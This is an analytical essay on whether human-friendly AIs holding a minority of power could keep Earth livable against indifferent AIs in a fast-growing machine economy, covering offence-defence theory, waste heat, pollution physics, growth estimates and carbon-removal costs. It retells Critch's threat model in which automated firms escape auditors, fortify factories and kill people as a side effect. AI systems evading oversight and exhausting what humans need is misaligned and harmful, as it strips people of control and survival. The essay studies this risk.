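# Could a Minority of Human-Friendly AIs Keep Earth Livable?

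## What situation does the question describe, and what would count as defence?

In a multipolar future, there are many powerful AI systems, and none is strong enough to command the rest. Companies or governments may own some of them, and others may answer to nobody. They trade, bargain and compete, much as states and large firms do today. People who write about the dangers of advanced AI often imagine a unipolar future instead, in which one system grows more powerful than everybody else put together.

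Suppose that such a world also has an economy that runs without people. Machines dig the ore, design the chips and build the factories, including the factories that make more machines. This economy doesn't have to wait twenty years for a new worker to grow up, so it could double in size much faster than any economy in history. Suppose too that most of the AIs running it are indifferent AIs, which neither value people nor hate them, and harm them only as a by-product of other aims. The rest are human-friendly AIs, which value human survival enough to spend substantial resources on it. The economy's industry warms the planet, alters its air and uses up its soil and water. The question is whether the friendly AIs could keep Earth livable, meaning that its air, temperature, light, water and soil let people live outdoors without machines to keep them alive.

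The friendly AIs' share of power, *s*, is the fraction of the world's industrial, computing and military resources that they control. The question assumes that *s* is below one half. Share of power matters more than the number of AIs, because one friendly AI might own a continent's worth of factories while a thousand indifferent ones own a warehouse each. A single number leaves out a good deal (an AI with most of the computers and no weapons is in a very different position from one with most of the weapons and no computers), but we need some such number to ask how large a minority has to be.

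### How people could die with nobody attacking them

The AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out a story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Competing firms sell a "management assistant" that studies a company's cash flow and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their job. Companies that leave decisions to people react more slowly and fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade with one another, and robot manufacturers join them. Together they form the "production web", whose members supply each other with everything they need. Their goods are cheap, and the workers they replace retire on generous terms. Loosely speaking, each company maximises production in its own sector, but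 its real objectives are encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters trained for productive business practice.

Critch gives reasons why nobody stops this. The companies switch to digital currencies of their own, so auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Competition law defines harm by its effect on consumers, who are doing very well. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives do not include keeping people alive, the factories are well defended and everybody depends on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

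The same essay retells the story with the details changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up with the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the new firms, and stricter countries must follow or lose significance. People die in every version. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out which steps. Competitive pressure to produce drives it here. Critch concludes that fixing the values of a particular AI system, or shutting it down, may not avert the outcome, and might even be harder than changing the structure in which all the systems compete. This is a problem for a friendly minority, because a company that declines to pave over a valley may leave it to a competitor.

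In a fast version of the scenario, a company releases software that bargains in ordinary language, other developers use it to set up self-running organisations, and within six months these have begun to build mines and factories. Early in the second year, three of the organisations start to cover the Earth's surface with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more per day until its resources run out. To avoid a fight, the three organisations divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own. These AIs can therefore make a treaty, but it protects them from each other and does nothing for people, and air still moves freely between the sectors.

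Critch offers the stories mainly to make the process easy to see, and takes no position on how fast such events could happen. Each version describes the step that kills people in a single, nearly identical sentence that gives no quantities. The essay doesn't address whether industry could deplete the oxygen before something else made the planet uninhabitable, which is a question of physics. The stories also include no friendly AIs. Once the companies no longer need human goodwill, none of them holds back for people's sake. If some AIs would hold back, the question becomes which side could stop the other, and what it would lose by doing so.

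### Why some AIs would care about people, and why they might be few

Developers have obvious reasons to want AIs that value people. It would be odd if every attempt to train such AIs failed completely, and nearly as odd if every attempt succeeded. Developers also differ in their methods and goals, so a mix of friendly and unfriendly AIs is a natural guess. Friendliness comes in degrees, and an AI counts as friendly here whether it spends a hundredth of its income on human survival or half.

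One reason to expect human-friendly AIs to be a minority is that training shapes what trainers can measure. For the companies in the production web, that was good business practice, and any concern for people would have had to be added separately. Competition then selects among the AIs that training produces. An AI that spends part of its income on people has less to reinvest, so its rivals grow a little faster, and anyone looking for a successful system to copy will copy one of them.

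The second reason seems weak when applied to food and housing. In an economy thousands of times the size of today's, feeding and housing all of humanity would take a tiny share of output, so a friendly AI would fall behind very slowly. In everything else it could use the same methods as its rivals and keep its share, an idea AI researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption. The second reason is stronger if keeping people alive means running heavy industry more slowly or away from Earth. So the friendly minority is best treated as a hard case, not a forecast. Friendly AIs with most of the world's power would find every form of defence easier.

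### What defence costs

Scholars of war have long asked when a weaker side can hold out, and they study this using the offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, describe it informally as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. They treat a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis as the foundation of the subject. Jervis distinguished between how well money spent on attack does against money spent on defence and how much a side gains by moving first. Most later writers focused on spending. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

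Garfinkel and Dafoe take an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance between attack and defence is 3 to 1, which is good for the defender. At that balance, friendly AIs with a little over a quarter of the world's resources could hold out against everyone else combined if they put everything they own into defence, because the attackers would have slightly less than three times as much. They would need half of all resources at a balance of 1 to 1, and a tenth at 9 to 1. In general, if the attacker must spend *r* times what the defender spends, the defender needs a share of about 1/(1 + *r*). These ratios are invented, but they show that a minority has to hope for some way of defending people in which *r* is well above one.

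Garfinkel and Dafoe's main contribution is the idea that this ratio may change. They start from a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who invests D. They measure the balance as D divided by the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success. This inverts Glaser and Kaufmann's fraction, so a larger number means an easier attack. They then ask how the balance changes as both sides invest more.

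In their model of a ground invasion, an attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. To break through at a point, it needs twice the defender's strength there, and each side can fit at most one unit of force at any point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. With one unit of force on each side, the formula gives a breakthrough of 0.8 units. With two or three units each it gives 1.2, with four each 0.8, and with five each nothing gets through. The two sides are equally strong in every case, but as both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough troops to hold every point.

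Software flaws follow a similar pattern in a second model. If a system has ten unknown flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random, the attacker finds an average of 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. It depends on an attack surface, their term for a set of points that an attacker can exploit and a defender can eventually cover. They add that the models are highly idealised, though reasonable changes to the assumptions did not disrupt the basic mechanism.

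For friendly AIs in a fast-growing economy this would be excellent news, if the atmosphere worked like a front.

### An attacker that means no harm

Much of the theory assumes an attacker that wants the defence to fail. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian presents a small model of this contest in which the outcome depends on "net effort", the defender's effort minus the attacker's. This looks much like clean-up set against pollution. Each side compares the cost of effort with what it has at stake. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to stake, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender must defend as hard as it can and the attacker keeps attacking.

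The encouraging half of that result does not apply to an indifferent AI. Varian's attacker gains something when the system fails, and gives up when causing a failure is no longer worth the effort. An indifferent AI gains nothing from people's deaths. A good defence cannot discourage it, because it smelts metal to get the metal and will keep smelting however well someone else cleans the air.

Indifference helps the defender in other ways, though. A polluter does not search for gaps, plan surprises or send its smoke where the filters are weakest. It may also accept a bargain that an enemy would refuse, since it does not mind people staying alive as long as it does not have to bear the burden.

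The defender also has no front line to hold, because a gas released on one continent reaches the others and no garrison can block it. Without a fixed set of points to guard, the defender never reaches the stage at which more spending covers the last one. A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose Earth can stand 100 units of net damage a year. The indifferent AIs run 80 units of industry, and each unit does one unit of damage. The friendly AIs have 20 units of industry, do no damage, and devote all of it to clean-up, with each unit removing two units of damage. Net damage is 80 − 40 = 40, which Earth can stand. If the whole economy grows fourfold with the same shares and technology, net damage rises to 320 − 160 = 160, which is over the limit.

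In the ground war, growth on both sides eventually helped the defender. Here it helps the polluter, because the economy grows on a planet of fixed size. Removing half of the damage therefore works only for a while. A lasting defence has to remove nearly all of the damage or stop the growth.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also argue that an offence-defence balance is specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so it often makes more sense to speak of "an" offence-defence balance than "the" balance. Pollution also involves several balances. For example, a fence and some guards may protect a field, but not from heat.

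### The total, the weakest link and the best shot

Damage to the air is the sum of what everyone emits, and economists have studied how individual contributions like these combine. A public good is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, such as national defence or a stable climate. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that individual efforts can combine into a public good in more than one way. Varian illustrates three of these ways with a city under siege. In the total-effort case, the city's safety depends on the strength of one wall, to which all the builders add their labour. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the height of the wall at its lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

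Each of these kinds of problem occurs at the scale of the planet. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, which the economist Scott Barrett wrote for *Resources* just after the 2007 climate conference in Bali, gives examples. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, since one country that failed to isolate its last patients could have kept the disease going for everyone. Deflecting an asteroid would be a best-shot problem, since a single effort is enough, and Barrett argues that one country would find it worthwhile to pay for the whole thing. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries.

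The best-shot case is the most favourable for a friendly minority, because it requires only enough money and nobody else's consent. The weakest-link case is the least favourable. A livable Earth looks at first like a total of everyone's efforts, which is already difficult for a minority. Friendly AIs with a fifth of the world's industry could close all of it and cut emissions by a fifth at most. The actual cut would be smaller because, as Barrett warned, carbon-heavy industries are likely to move to other countries when only a few countries cut their emissions.

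The friendly AIs would also be tempted to leave the job to each other. In Varian's total-effort model, when each party decides alone, the one with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work. Adding parties who care equally does not raise the total effort, although the best amount for the group rises with each one. Taken literally, this means ten equally friendly AIs acting separately would put only as much total effort into protecting humanity as one of them would alone. The result depends on simple assumptions, including a constant cost per unit of effort, and AIs that share a goal may find it easier to pool their resources than nations do. Still, it implies that a given share of power would protect humanity less if many friendly AIs used it separately than if they followed one plan.

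Fast growth makes the problem harder because the outcome depends less on everyone's total effort and more on the weakest link. When Barrett wrote, the United States and China, the two largest emitters, were each responsible for no more than a quarter of the problem, and national economies grow by a few per cent a year, so a defector could damage the climate only slowly. Ten AIs might instead each cause 5 units of damage a year on a planet that can withstand 100. Nine agree to stop, but the tenth, a hold-out, refuses the common limit and its industry keeps doubling. After five doublings, it alone causes 160 units a year. If industry can grow like that, an agreement to limit it must bind everyone with the capacity to grow, just as the campaign against smallpox had to reach every country. Some repairs, however, might be single large projects, like deflecting an asteroid, which a determined minority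 could carry out alone.

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with a low island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of the sea dyke and the lowest stretch determines whether everyone drowns. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the economist Michael Brooks objected that islanders could each build a dyke around all sides of their own land. If two owners split a square island down the middle, each has a shoreline two sides long, and closing off the inland boundary adds a third. Protection then costs half as much again for a dyke of the same height, but it no longer depends on the neighbour. If both owners act separately, they build five sides' worth of dyke between them (the second can use the first one's inland wall), whereas a joint dyke around the island would need four. Self-protection is therefore wasteful, but it is sometimes still the better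 choice, for example when the neighbour would build nothing.

On a spoiled planet, the equivalent of a wall around one's own land would be an enclave, a closed habitat on Earth or off it that keeps people alive when the world outside cannot. The comparison is imperfect because people in an enclave may have to make their own air, whereas Brooks's islander still has ordinary land under an open sky behind the dyke.

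### What would count as success

Survival in enclaves is better than extinction but worse than life on an Earth where people can walk about, so success needs three levels. The highest is a livable Earth in the sense given above. The middle level is survival in enclaves, which could hold anywhere from a few thousand people in a shelter to several billion in roofed cities. At the lowest level, people survive only as stored data, such as genomes or detailed brain scans, from which somebody might one day make living people again. Whether that counts as survival depends on whether a copy of a person is the same person, which philosophers dispute.

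Friendly AIs have four kinds of defence. They can repair the environment as fast as the indifferent AIs damage it, by cleaning the air, removing heat, and restoring soil and water. They can offer the indifferent AIs something in exchange for running their industry in a way, at a pace or in a place that leaves Earth livable. They can force restraint by threatening or destroying the industry of those that refuse. Or they can shelter people in enclaves. This gives up on the outdoors from the start, and it is also the fallback if the other defences fail.

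## Which changes would make Earth unlivable, and can any of them be kept out?

People, crops and wild animals live in a layer about a kilometre thick where air, water and soil meet. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) puts this layer at less than a thousandth of the planet's volume. A machine economy has little need for this layer and could ruin it by digging it up, changing the air, blocking sunlight or releasing too much heat. A friendly AI with a well-guarded territory could keep out the diggers, but its guards could do little about changes to the air, sunlight or heat.

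### Land, water and rock

Extraction kills people by depriving them of food and water, as mines and factories cover farmland and pumps empty aquifers. It advances only as fast as machines can move in, and they have to cross a border to do so. It is therefore the one harm that a large enough garrison can stop, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's ground war. Water is a partial exception, because somebody upstream can drain a river before it reaches the border.

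Industry could need a great deal of land. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, designs a thin, short-lived solar panel for a fast-growing economy. Covering all the land on Earth with these panels would deliver about 6 petawatts (6 × 10¹⁵ watts). *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts humanity's current energy use at about 633 exajoules a year, which comes to 2 × 10¹³ watts. An economy running on Binder's panels would therefore need all of Earth's land by the time it used 300 times as much energy as today's, after a little over eight doublings.

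A fence can keep out excavators but not their by-products. Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* that energy use, material use and waste on a finite planet all feed back on one another. For example, copper miners already process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder estimates that an economy ten times the size of today's would be working ores with about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock-forming minerals, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Industry would probably switch to aluminium for most purposes before ores got that poor. But any energy it used to crush rock would still turn into heat, and if that energy came from coal, the carbon dioxide would spread beyond the fence.

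### The air

Winds carry a gas around the world at the latitude where it was released in a few weeks, and into the other hemisphere in about a year. Most of the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer came from rich northern countries, but the ozone hole opened over Antarctica.

Carbon dioxide kills mainly by trapping heat. The supply of fuel limits the damage, but the limit is high. Nachtrieb and Smith list about 21 trillion tonnes of coal resources. By a rough calculation, burning all of it would release some 55 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If between half and all of that stayed in the air, the concentration would rise from about 430 parts per million to between 4,000 and 7,500. At the usual estimate of 3 kelvin of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide (a kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius), Earth would warm by another 10 to 12 K. Industry could cause much of this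 warming with a fraction of the coal. If emissions doubled every year from today's roughly 40 billion tonnes, the air would contain enough carbon dioxide for a further 6 K of warming after about eight years.

The oxygen supply is much safer. Factories use it up in Critch's stories, but burning all that coal would consume only about 4% of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which would feel like moving 300 metres uphill. Lowering oxygen from 21% to 15% of the air would take about seven times as much fuel, and would still leave everybody with air no thinner than Bogotá's. Burning also releases heat in nearly fixed proportion to the oxygen it consumes, whatever the fuel. An economy that ran on such fuel and doubled every year would give off about 10¹⁷ watts by the time oxygen fell to 15%. That is ten times the level at which heat alone warms the planet by 6 K, so people would die of heat long before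 they ran short of oxygen. This argument doesn't cover an AI that removed oxygen slowly and on purpose, perhaps because it corrodes machinery.

How far a poison spreads depends on how long it lasts. Rain washes sulphur dioxide and dust out of the lower air within days or weeks, so a territory far upwind of the factories gets some protection from distance. Gases that last for years reach everyone, though the atmosphere dilutes them enormously. It would take about 12 billion tonnes of a gas as heavy as chlorine to reach one part per million worldwide, even if none of it broke down. But the ozone-destroying gases did their damage at a few parts per billion. An industry hundreds of times the size of today's could unintentionally release a dangerous amount of some pollutant, and it is hard to say in advance which one.

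### Sunlight

Dimming the sunlight that reaches Earth would kill through cold and hunger. Earth settles at the temperature where it radiates as much energy as it absorbs, and the energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Losing 8% of its sunlight would therefore cool the average surface by about 6 K, and extra ice would cool it further by reflecting more light. The last ice age was about 6 K colder than today. Harvests would suffer from both the cold and the lack of light.

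The most obvious threat is a large fleet of solar collectors in space. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) warns that capturing sunlight there could reduce the energy reaching Earth's surface and make the survival of other life much less probable. No border on the ground can keep out this shading. But a collector, unlike a gas, stays in one piece and has an orbit and an owner, so other AIs can find it, object to it or attack it.

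A complete swarm of collectors inside Earth's orbit would block the planet's sunlight but eventually give off all the energy it absorbed as infrared radiation. About as much energy would reach Earth as before, so the planet would be dark but not frozen, and the plants would die for lack of light. This is avoidable if the swarm's builders leave a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is less than half a billionth of the Sun's output by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures.

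### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that industry and computing use ends up as waste heat, even with cleaner technology. This heat can leave the planet only as radiation into space. The introduction to the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* identifies waste heat as the physical limit on Earth that would be hardest for a fast-growing machine economy to engineer around.

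The astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming from a simple energy balance. Sunlight arrives at S = 1,360 watts per square metre, and Earth reflects a fraction A = 0.3 of it. The planet's surface has four times the area of its shadow, so it absorbs an average of S(1 − A)/4 = 238 watts per square metre. Industry adds Q watts per square metre. Outgoing radiation has to rise by the same proportion as the total input, and it goes as the fourth power of temperature. If the average surface temperature starts at T₀ = 288 K (15 °C), the warming ΔT is given by

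ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/(S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1.

If Earth warms by 6 K, from 288 to 294 K, its radiation rises by a factor of (294/288)⁴ = 1.086. An extra 8.6% on 238 watts per square metre is about 20 watts per square metre, or 10¹⁶ watts over the whole Earth. Today's waste heat is 0.04 watts per square metre and warms the planet by about a hundredth of a kelvin.

| Warming | Added heat per square metre | Total power | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings from today |
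|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 20 W | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ W | 520 | 9.0 |
| 12 K | 42 W | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ W | 1,070 | 10.1 |
| 42 K | 172 W | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ W | 4,400 | 12.1 |

People shed heat by sweating, which fails when the air is both hot and humid. The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that warming of about 7 K would begin to make some regions deadly at times, even for a healthy person resting in the shade. Warming of 11 or 12 K would do the same to the places where most people now live. Warming of 42 K would bring the average temperature to 57 °C, and so much water vapour would rise into the upper atmosphere that sunlight would split it and the hydrogen would escape into space. Planetary scientists call this a moist greenhouse. The oceans would take a very long time to disappear, but the heat would already have made it impossible to live outdoors.

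Only one doubling of industry separates dangerous heat in some regions from deadly heat in most.

Balbi and Lingam regard their warming figures as underestimates because their formula leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. In the formula, each extra watt per square metre warms the surface by about 0.3 K. Climate scientists usually estimate nearly 0.8 K with feedbacks included. At that rate, 6 K of warming would require only about 200 times today's energy use, which a growing economy would reach about one and a half doublings sooner than the formula implies.

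Astronomers sometimes express such limits on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much power they use. In Carl Sagan's version the level is (log₁₀P − 6)/10, with P in watts. Humanity is at about 0.73, the 6 K threshold is almost exactly at level 1, and the moist greenhouse begins at 1.09. (Balbi and Lingam print a lower ceiling, 0.85 to 0.9, which does not seem to follow from their own energy balance. Power use at those levels would warm the planet by less than 1 K.)

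### Where the energy comes from

The same amount of electricity can add quite different amounts of heat, depending on how it is generated. A fusion plant releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in seawater, so all of it counts towards Q. A plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 100 watts of heat to the planet for every 40 watts of electricity it delivered.

A solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway. The electricity ends up as heat in a factory instead of in the soil. The panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Suppose a panel receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, reflects 5% of it and delivers 40 watts of electricity. If the ground underneath would have reflected 15%, the panel adds 20 watts of heat. On pale sand that reflects 35%, it adds 60 watts, which is more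 than it delivers but less than the fusion plant's 100.

Power beamed down from space lacks this advantage. The satellites collect light that would have missed Earth, so delivering 40 watts adds 40 watts of new heat, plus whatever the air and the receiving station absorb on the way. That is at least twice what the panel on ordinary ground adds. It also has no natural limit, since there is far more sunlight in space than on the ground.

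The energy source determines which harm comes first. Solar panels would run out of land at about 6 petawatts, short of the 10 petawatts that would warm the planet by 6 K, so an economy built on them would take people's farmland before it made the planet dangerously hot. Coal would ruin the climate through carbon dioxide, and the world's entire coal resource would last less than two years at 10 petawatts. Waste heat would be the first limit only if the AIs had fusion, power from space or a comparable source, which might include solar panels floating on the oceans. Binder considers fusion speculative, but if it works, fuel will not be the constraint. By Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate, the oceans hold enough deuterium to last about 50 million years at 10 petawatts.

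### Can anyone keep the heat out?

Heat released on land spreads less evenly than a gas, so a region full of factories would be hotter than one far away, just as cities are hotter than the countryside. But winds and ocean currents carry heat across borders. Air conditioning can cool a closed room but can't cool a landscape, and a country that tried to cool itself would have to release the heat somewhere, probably on its neighbours.

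The friendly AIs could gain some time by choosing a cold region to protect. Six kelvin is an average, and people in northern Canada or Siberia could live with warming that would be unbearable in Bengal. Each doubling of industry roughly doubles the warming, so a region that stays livable up to 12 K of warming instead of 6 K has only about one more doubling time before it becomes unlivable.

The oceans would also delay the warming. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) cites a figure of 4.76 × 10²³ joules for the heat needed to warm the climate by 1 °C. By that figure, 10¹⁶ watts would cause about two-thirds of a degree of warming in the first year. If waste heat doubled every year, warming would reach 6 K nearly three years after industry passed the heat output that eventually causes 6 K. Industry would by then be giving off about seven times as much heat, enough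 to warm the planet by some 36 K in the end. The real delay would probably be shorter, since fast heating has no time to reach the deeper ocean and land warms before water does. Even so, friendly AIs would act too late if they waited for people to feel the heat.

Zhu and Zhu are less reliable on the present danger. They predict that what they call "un-emitted waste heat" will make the global ecosystem collapse in 6.5 years. The quantity they use is about 35 times all the energy that people consume, so almost all of it must be heat trapped by greenhouse gases. Their prediction therefore doesn't indicate how soon waste heat from AI would matter.

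### How fast could industry grow?

If energy use keeps growing at past rates, waste heat will not become a serious problem for centuries. World energy use grew by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, according to Nachtrieb and Smith, and at that rate the 6 K threshold is nearly 300 years away. Balbi and Lingam assume growth of about 1% a year and find that habitable conditions end within roughly a thousand years.

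Nachtrieb and Smith also consider growth of 15% a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity demand. At that rate, they find that the average surface temperature would reach their limit of 100 °C in 67 years. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) notes that people would die much earlier. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives about 42 years to reach 6 K of warming at the same growth rate. But both calculations apply the growth rate of a small sector (AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024) to the world's total energy use, which is hard to justify unless AI can make the rest of the economy grow as well.

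The argument that it can depends on machines building machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, makes two rough estimates of how long a fully automated economy would take to double its stock of robots. One starts from American manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half of its physical capital, so it could reproduce that capital in about two years. Running the factories day and night under very capable AI management might cut this to a year or less.

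The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and matches the most productive people might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in five months. But new robots also need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. After correcting for this and for cheaper AI labour, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year. They give this method less weight and present the whole analysis as a rough research note. Elsewhere in the note they say only that the first doublings would take roughly a few years.

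Binder's method is more careful. He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Let *x* be a list of the outputs of all the sectors. Let the table A give the materials and services that each sector uses per unit of output, D the equipment it wears out, and K the equipment it holds. If nobody consumes anything and every sector grows at the same rate *g*, then

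x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth an economy can sustain if its output first replaces what production uses up and wears out, and the rest becomes new equipment. Binder applies this method to 398 sectors, adding robots at $30,000 each and the computers to run them, and allowing for construction delays and poorer ores. In this model, output doubles every 9 to 14 months, with no new technology beyond what is needed to replace human workers.

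Other assumptions raise or lower this figure. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) finds that an economy that reinvests only half of its output doubles every 20 months, and one that gives up fossil fuels takes closer to two years than one. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* has a central estimate of a doubling every four to eight months. It assumes that the machines drop the offices and driver's cabs that exist only for human workers, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and revive old production methods that needed more labour and less capital. Binder finds that a solar power system with better technology could reproduce itself in weeks, though he allows that robots and chips might hold back the rest of the economy. Davidson and Hadshar also think that doublings might eventually take days or weeks, and note that fruit flies can double their numbers in days.

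### Reasons to doubt the growth estimates

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder answers that such forecasts amount to predicting that full automation will not happen. That seems right, but it means that his numbers are conditional too, since they describe what follows if machines can do all the work.

Readers of the series raised more specific doubts. One argued that computer chips could be the bottleneck because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the physical capital the economy needs and that more spending could compensate for long lead times, but he had not studied the question in detail. Another reader asked who would buy all the goods. That is a good objection to explosive growth in an economy that serves human customers, but a much weaker one here, where indifferent AIs own the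 factories and may want more factories.

Some kinds of work may also resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, but the heat limit is at nine doublings. The argument therefore depends on his further guess that AI would have learned the last tasks by then.

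*Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) disputes the extrapolation itself and rejects, on statistical grounds, even steady growth of 1% a year. It also cites ten scenarios for Earth's next thousand years, and industry keeps growing in only four of them. Past trends are a poor guide to an economy that can manufacture its own workers, but nothing forces growth to continue. The AIs could run out of things to want. But they would have little reason to stop for their own comfort, because chips can run at 80 °C and 6 K of warming would be a minor expense for a data centre.

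Once the economy is making mostly machines, the 520-fold growth that brings 6 K of warming would take nine years at one doubling a year. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years for its first doubling and two for its second, which would raise the total to thirteen years. If every doubling took two years, the total would be eighteen, and at Part 3's pace it would be between three and six. Greater efficiency would add little time in heavy industry, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the energy that thermodynamics requires. Perfecting them would allow only about one more doubling before the same warming. Computing has far more room for improvement.

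### What would abstention achieve?

The simplest thing for the friendly AIs to do is to stop contributing to the damage. Suppose that they control a share *s* of industry and shut all of it down. The remaining share, 1 − s, keeps doubling. To reach the same total heat, it has to make up for the missing part by growing by an extra factor of 1/(1 − s), which takes

log₂(1/(1 − s)) doublings.

With a tenth of the world's industry, the delay is 0.15 of a doubling, or about 55 days if the economy doubles every year. With a quarter, it is five months. A minority can never achieve a delay of a full doubling, because that would take half of the world's industry. Slower growth lengthens the delay, to 111 days for a tenth if doubling takes two years, but the wait for the limit grows in the same proportion. If doubling took two weeks, the delay for a tenth would be about two days.

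Even this is generous, since the indifferent AIs would probably take over the abandoned mines and power stations.

As a milder version, the friendly AIs could keep their existing factories but stop growing. This would delay the heat by almost exactly as long, because after nine doublings hardly any of the world's industry would be more than a few years old. But if they started with a tenth of the world's industry and the rest doubled nine times, their share would fall to about 0.02%. By the time the heat arrived, they would have almost nothing left with which to clean up, bargain, fight or build shelters.

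## Could the friendly AIs undo the damage as fast as it is done?

The friendly AIs could grow as fast as everybody else, instead of freezing their industry, and use part of their output for repairs. Whether they could keep up depends on the clean-up ratio, *k*, which is the resources needed to undo one unit of damage divided by the resources the polluter puts into the activity that causes it. In the earlier made-up example, one unit of friendly industry cleaned up after two units of indifferent industry, so *k* was one half.

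*k* depends on how much of the polluter's spending is counted. A steelmaker that runs on coal pays for ore, furnaces and robots as well as electricity. Most of the figures below compare the clean-up with the polluter's energy supply alone. The world spends roughly a tenth of its income on energy, so *k* is about ten times smaller when everything the polluter buys is counted.

### Carbon dioxide

Burning a mole of carbon (12 grams) releases 394 kilojoules of heat and makes 44 grams of carbon dioxide, which mixes with the air. Separating it again takes energy, however good the machine. For a gas that makes up a fraction *x* of the air, the minimum per mole is approximately

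W = RT ln(1/x),

where R is the gas constant (8.3 joules per mole per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 K and 420 parts per million, W is a little under 20 kilojoules. Taylor, Marston and colleagues (2025), in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a report for the American Physical Society, express this minimum as 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne. Compressing the gas for burial adds about 11 kilojoules per mole. The total is then 8% of the heat that came from burning the carbon.

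The polluter can't use all of that heat, though. The coal plant in Taylor and colleagues' example turns a third of it into electricity, about 145 kilojoules per mole of carbon dioxide. They say existing and planned capture machines use three to ten times the theoretical minimum energy. *The inconvenient truth about direct air capture* (Jia and Kirk, 2026) gives a higher range of 1,500 to 3,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne captured and stored.

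| Capture and storage | Energy per mole | *k* against coal-fired electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 31 kJ | 0.2 |
| Three to ten times the minimum for capture | 70–205 kJ | 0.5–1.4 |
| Jia and Kirk's range | 240–475 kJ | 1.6–3.3 |

An efficient gas-fired plant generates about three times as much electricity per tonne of carbon dioxide, which would cut these ratios to a third.

The higher range seems realistic for today's technology. Long-Innes and Struchtrup (2022) analysed Carbon Engineering's design for a plant that would capture a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It needs 273 megawatts, or about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per tonne, and wastes 92% of that. Jia and Kirk conclude that air capture on a scale that matters to the climate is deeply problematic. *The thermodynamics of direct air capture* (Lackner, 2013) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because the minimum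 energy required by thermodynamics could cost as little as $1 to $2 per tonne. The two views are compatible, since Jia and Kirk describe present machines and Lackner describes the thermodynamic limit. AIs that can run a whole economy would presumably build plants whose energy use falls between the two. Taylor and colleagues expect the limit to be harder to approach than in a power station, because carbon dioxide is so dilute in air.

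The ratio is more hopeful when measured in money. The US National Academies found published estimates of $100 to $1,000 per tonne captured. World income is roughly $120 trillion a year, or $3,000 for each tonne emitted. Dividing the cost of capture by everything the polluters spend therefore gives a *k* between about 0.03 and 0.3.

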